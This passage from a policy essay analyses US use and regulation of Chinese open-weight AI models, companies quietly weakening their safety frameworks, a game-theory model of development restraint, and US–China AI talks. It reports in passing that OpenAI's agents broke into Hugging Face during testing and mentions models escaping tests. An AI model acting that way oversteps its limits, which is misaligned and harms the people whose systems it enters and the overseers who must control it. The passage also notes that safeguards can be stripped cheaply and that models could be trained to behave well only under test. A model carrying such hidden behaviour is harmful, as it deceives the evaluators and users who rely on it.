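Foreign customers set a condition that changed how Z.ai releases models, but it wasn't a safety condition. Cheung and Wang quote Zixuan Li, the company's product director, as saying that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Li also called it "necessary to be open right now" in that interview, which Uren (2026) quotes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Buyers who didn't trust Z.ai with their data wanted the weights, so Z.ai released them, which can't be undone. Market access can therefore work against a norm of withholding dangerous models.

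American companies now use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They examined three companies closely, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
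- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of the models could take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

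Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so the first condition of the Brussels effect is missing. Alibaba's model serves Airbnb's guests every day, but Alibaba has no contract with Airbnb that an American regulator could threaten. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, cites the chairmen's figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model site over the previous year.

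The chairmen attribute this demand to low cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. Uren gives similar reasons and adds that the models are useful for cybersecurity. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, the model's weaker, or at least less clumsy, safeguards were a selling point.

Companies that resell Chinese models in Europe advertise much the same qualities. Opper's *MiniMax M2.5 Fast* page advertises hosting in Finland, no training on customers' prompts by default, and the option of a data-protection agreement. EUrouter's *MiniMax M2.5* page lists prices and guarantees that data stays in the EU. These sellers presumably know what their customers ask about, and they emphasize where the data goes rather than how the model could be misused.

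In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. This is too harsh on security. Airbnb took a precaution by running Qwen on American servers, which the chairmen accept greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The companies also gave the committees internal evaluation records, so they did at least some testing.

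Montgomery is closer to the truth about dangerous capabilities, partly for economic reasons. Airbnb suffers if its assistant gives a guest false information or leaks an address, so it has a reason to test for those failures, but it loses nothing if a stranger downloads the same weights and attacks a hospital. Ordinary buyers will therefore reward reliability and privacy, which the AIIA commitments already emphasise, but not safeguards against severe misuse. A bank or an insurer that would have to pay for the damage from AI-assisted attacks has more reason to care, but it can't protect itself by refusing to buy the attacker's model.

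Chinese officials and scholars hope that foreign demand for Chinese models will spread China's rules abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese models gives weight to Beijing's proposals for governing AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules".

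Foreign adopters of Chinese models may accept some technical standards, because software built around Alibaba's Qwen models works best with other Qwen models. Governance norms are less likely to spread this way. A company in Jakarta that downloads the weights can ignore China's rules, and Alibaba can just as easily ignore Indonesia's. If Beijing restricts exports of China's best models, those models will not spread any rules abroad.

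### Conditions and exclusions

The chairmen mostly propose restricting foreign models because of where their developers are from, rather than what those developers did. They recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product for buyers, and an American programme to build competing open models. Congress was already considering a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

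| Measure | What a Chinese developer would have to do | Would safer behaviour help? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most advanced models | Test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents | Yes |
| The same safety tests for every model on the US market | Pass the tests | Yes |
| House chairmen's bar on federal use | Stop being Chinese, or obtain a narrow waiver | Only if waivers depend on safety |
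| Sanctions for copying American models | Stop copying them | No |

In the earlier calculation, a ban based on nationality makes p and q both zero, so complying gains the developer nothing, whatever the market is worth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions for copying were "on the table". These would depend on what a developer does, but they would give Moonshot a reason to train its models differently, not to test them for biological risks.

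The threat of exclusion can still encourage caution, but only as long as a developer thinks its behaviour could change the outcome. The threat may have been one reason Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. But Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and publishing a safety report is unlikely to get it removed.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic US congressman, has supported both approaches. He co-sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act, which MeriTalk reports would bar federal agencies from using Chinese-linked AI without special approval. In June 2025 he told a hearing that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to The Washington Times (2025). That requirement would give developers in both countries the same reason to test.

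### Testing every model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes the fullest case for conditional access. It proposes that the United States test all highly capable models, before and after release, for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the market, and the government could withdraw one if later tests found a flaw. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 shows that American testers can already examine a Chinese model. China could hardly call the principle unfair, since it screens foreign AI services before they reach the Chinese public.

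Some in the industry support this. After officials suggested restricting Chinese models, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking for continued access to open models with "proportionate safeguards", and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic, which did not sign, favours testing all sufficiently capable models but also wants measures against Chinese developers that copy American ones. Both positions suit the companies' businesses, so their agreement on testing is more useful than their disagreement about China.

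The proposal's weak point is withdrawal, because open weights can't be recalled once they are published. Open-weight models would therefore have to be tested before release, and the US government can't require that of a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States. It could only offer incentives, such as access to large American customers and hosting companies.

Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Bot Mutiny reports the chairmen's finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. If testers examine a model as released, it may pass and still be dangerous a week later. If they strip its safeguards first, perhaps no highly capable open-weight model would pass, including Meta's. Conditional access would then amount to a ban on strong open models, applied equally to American and Chinese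 developers. Chinese developers could still comply by keeping their weights private, but American buyers would then have to use a Chinese API, which Li says they won't do.

### The security case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion are partly worried about risks that safety tests can't rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but write insecure code in certain situations. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This may be an accident of training, but a government has to decide what to run on a military network before it knows the cause.

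Dependence is another concern. The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model, unlike a hosted service, keeps working if relations break down. But DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests that replacing a model can be slow, and Chinese developers could put future versions under stricter licences or stop publishing them.

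These are good reasons for a government to choose its own suppliers carefully. A procurement bar limited to sensitive federal systems can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve Moonshot's behaviour. The case for a bar is weaker for an Airbnb chatbot on American servers, and weaker still as a response to misuse, because procurement rules don't constrain attackers. The chairmen cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

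US officials could use both approaches if they applied them to different kinds of work. They could exclude Chinese models from military and intelligence systems, and allow them in less sensitive work if their developers publish dangerous-capability evaluations, including tests with the safeguards removed. They could start with the chairmen's proposed waivers. Requiring such tests for a waiver, and not only the lack of an American alternative, would give Alibaba, whose models American companies already use, a commercial reason to run the tests.

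## Does rivalry weaken the norms instead?

Competition has weakened at least one safety release norm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, citing the likely behaviour of competitors as one reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made parts of their policies depend on what other developers do. The competitors that mattered most were probably American, though fear of falling behind China makes it harder to pass a rule that would slow all American developers.

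### The pledges to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The framework set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to comply.

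Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

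Anthropic kept three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or would dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
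| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. The third promise is more encouraging because it commits Anthropic to learning from its rivals, and the wording does not exclude Chinese ones.

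Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, an Anthropic insider points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the change abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Both can be right. The old policy allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments, but it would have had to do so publicly, when critics could ask whether competitors really had left it no choice. The new policy contains no general pledge, so Anthropic would not have to justify breaking one.

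OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the adjustment and to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework had a less direct exception, because its threshold covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

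### Changes the companies did not announce

Anthropic at least explained its change at length. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers revise their safety frameworks without telling readers what they changed. It covers the twelve developers with published frameworks, seven of which had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and asked whether each change was material, for example because it altered a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a bad test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

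For the eight revisions that came with a company account of the changes, a reader could not have learned of 64 percent of the 392 material changes from that account. For about half of these, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment involved but not the specific change. For the rest, 30 percent of the total, it mentioned nothing relevant. The other four revisions were all xAI's, and xAI published no account for them.

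Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48 percent. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
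|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |

Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's latest one strengthened more commitments than they weakened, which is evidence against a uniform decline. The totals also give every commitment equal weight, although losing a pledge to pause matters more than losing a reporting detail.

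Some individual changes made commitments less specific or less binding. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x", relative to 2020–2024 rates. It later dropped the number and changed the baseline to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. Version 2 made this optional, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

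The study's main weakness is its coding. An AI model helped with the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other AI models checked the results, so no second person coded the changes independently. The checkers often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though they agreed much more about whether commitments had become weaker.

California's law requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but the justification can be as vague as a changelog. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy of the old text would do this almost automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

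### Drift without a decision

Norms can also weaken without anyone deciding that they should. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the erosion looked more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

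Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They compare these companies with NASA before *Challenger*, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. In all three cases they find pressure to produce, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that did not reach the people in charge, and regulators who had grown too close to the industry. An AI developer that releases a model without incident may take this as evidence that its tests work and set lower safety requirements for the next one. It also defines, runs and enforces most of those tests itself, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

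Investigators documented these three organisations so well because all three had disasters. A company that rightly relaxed a pointless rule would not have attracted an official inquiry. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends badly.

The theory also fits some of the changes better than others. Anthropic's managers had not stopped noticing a deviation, since they knew they were dropping the pause pledge and publicly argued for doing so. Google DeepMind's missing number fits the theory better. But if changelogs were incomplete only because large companies share information poorly internally, they should omit strengthened commitments about as often as weakened ones. Zhu thinks the difference fits decoupling better, but does not claim that anyone meant to hide the changes.

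### Chinese competition, American competition or better knowledge?

Some of the weakening happened too early for Chinese competition to be a likely cause. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 commitments in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. Its stated reasons were mostly about testing. It said that a three-month schedule made teams test often at the expense of testing well, and that specific methods went out of date. These reasons are believable, since nobody had run such a policy before, but they are also convenient, because they can justify a vaguer rule as well as a better one, and Anthropic often chose to be "less prescriptive".

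Anthropic cited competition as a reason for the 2026 change, but not Chinese competition in particular. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That description fitted OpenAI and Google better than any Chinese company. Two months later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier.

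Anthropic's policy helps separate the effects of American and Chinese competition. If every Chinese developer had stopped work in February 2026, Anthropic would still have had several close competitors and the same reason to avoid a unilateral pledge. If every American competitor had stopped instead, Anthropic might have had a clear lead, depending on whether a rival eight months behind counts as one that will "soon" catch up. With a clear lead, its first conditional promise would have required it to delay a dangerous model. American competition was therefore enough to explain the change, while Chinese competition alone might not have been.

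China matters more in the argument about government rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's more modest proposals. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which a slower pace of development would not remove. This reply depends on export controls continuing to limit China's access to chips.

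### A game of conditional restraint

A simple game shows why even developers that would prefer to be careful may rush. Two developers each have a powerful model whose safeguards are not ready. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold its model back or release it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| A developer's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival releases |
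|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It releases | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that releasing alone has a payoff of 3. Both developers would then like joint restraint best, but a developer that restrains alone gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. The average payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for release, so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. If p is 60 percent, restraint averages 2.4 and release 2.6, so two developers that both want joint restraint may both release because neither trusts the other enough.

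Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first product captures the market. Releasing is then worth 3p + 2 on average, which is more than the 4p from restraint whatever p is. Even a developer that is certain its rival will restrain does better by releasing. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would each get if both restrained.

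A conditional promise helps in the first game. If each developer says it will restrain as long as the other does, and each can check, trust rises above two-thirds and both restrain. In the second game a promise alone does not help, because each developer gains by breaking it. Verification can still help if it gives early warning. Suppose both promise to restrain, but each will release if it catches the other preparing to. A developer that secretly prepares gets 2 if its rival notices in time and 5 otherwise. If the chance of being noticed in time is d, it gets 5 − 3d on average, so keeping the promise is better when d is above one-third.

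The warning has to come before the release, because by the time anyone can see that Moonshot has published a model's weights, it is too late. Outsiders would need to see the preparations, which companies usually keep secret. Because developers release models repeatedly, one that cheats today can expect its rivals to stop restraining themselves on later models. That threat can partly replace early warning, but it does not reduce the harm from the first release.

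Having more rivals makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a developer in the first game has four rivals, each 90 percent likely to show restraint, and one release is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all four show restraint is about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds the developer needs. Anthropic's second promise has the same problem, since it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about "all competitors". Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions holds.

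The payoffs can also differ between developers. Releasing alone might be worth 3 to a company that sells to cautious banks and 5 to one that needs a famous open-weight model to win customers. The second company will release whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will release too.

A government can change the payoffs by penalizing developers that release models without adequate safeguards. A legal penalty of 3 would reduce the payoffs from releasing in the second game from 5 and 2 to 2 and −1, so restraint would be better whatever the rival does. But an American law has little power over a Chinese developer that gives its models away.

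### The calls to slow down

Employees and leaders of AI companies asked for something like this in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

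Amodei gave two reasons for the change of view. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Amodei treated the break-in as a warning to every company, since similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. The change therefore looks more like a response to a shared hazard than imitation of a rival.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already objected to slowing down, and Parekh summarised the two governments' response as "Washington and Beijing pass". The leaders in favour were offering to slow down together and asking the government to enforce it for everyone. This shows that they prefer joint restraint to joint release, as both games assume, but not that any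 of them would slow down first, since a company gives up little by supporting a rule that is never adopted.

Anthropic took the first of the three steps without waiting for its competitors when it committed to embedded evaluators, and it has since begun working with the evaluators. They address the verification problem directly, because they would see a company preparing to break a promise before it released anything. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese developer is known to have made a comparable offer, so the evaluators may reassure OpenAI about Anthropic without reassuring either company about Moonshot.

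In the November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a pacing rule. The pacing rule might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would restrict use inside the company, which safety release norms mostly haven't covered.

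Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

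A rule that slows every company equally does tend to preserve the leader's position, although a waiting period triggered by a much stronger model would restrict the leader first. Large companies can also afford auditors more easily than small ones. These objections are good reasons for the government to set the thresholds itself and to exempt small developers, but they don't show that joint restraint is a bad idea. In the game, a rule changes what a company gains from releasing early, no matter who proposed it.

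### The case for going first

Amodei defends voluntary restraint by arguing that it changes other developers' incentives, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In hiring, for example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. If careless companies lose staff and sales, the payoff from releasing alone might fall from 5 to 3, which would make restraint possible. A visible example of restraint can also raise each developer's estimate of p.

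The best evidence for this view is that safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve, and laws based on them followed. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, which resembled Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, suggests that one developer's example can influence developers in China too. The earlier threshold example also supports this view, because nothing spreads in it unless one developer is willing to go first, and a developer whose policy depends entirely on what its competitors do will not.

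The evidence is weaker for more burdensome practices. Most companies copied the idea of a framework but not its strictest promises, and Z.ai copied a delay but made it short. Amodei's account of hiring makes his own company look good, and American and Chinese companies probably compete for fewer of the same recruits and customers than American companies do with one another. A leader can also set a bad example. Any developer that wants to drop a pledge to pause can now point out that Anthropic, which wrote the first one, found it unworkable.

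Amodei also acknowledges that an example works best when it comes from the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the race. A company can always justify its next release by arguing that it needs to lead in order to set an example. The argument is more convincing when the company gives up something specific, as Anthropic did when it limited sales of Mythos Preview.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

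A rule that covered both American and Chinese developers would need the two governments to cooperate. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials started discussing AI as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the first such discussion on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

The visit produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them as a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House gave the dialogue a more ambitious-sounding name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

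A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the Chinese side wanted from the November meeting. The commentary, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, said the two sides could first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. The third topic was a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. The first two would help with verification, since neither side can check whether the other has shown restraint until they agree on when restraint is needed.

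Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a new round of the dialogue was under way. He described the incident channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly. Neither government is known to have published a detailed account of the round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but does not specify them. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could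 constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. AI chips and export controls were among the disputes that remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

None of the published agreements tells a developer what to do before it releases a model. The incident channel comes closest. If it covers models that escape from tests, as the Chinese commentary proposes, each government could learn about a danger before its own developers run into it. But the governments would have to pass the warnings on to the companies. They would also report incidents through the channel only after they happened, so it couldn't provide the early warning that would deter a developer from breaking a promise to wait.

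Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Even a modest agreement, such as a common list of tests to run before publishing weights, would give developers in each country a way to judge what the other side was doing.
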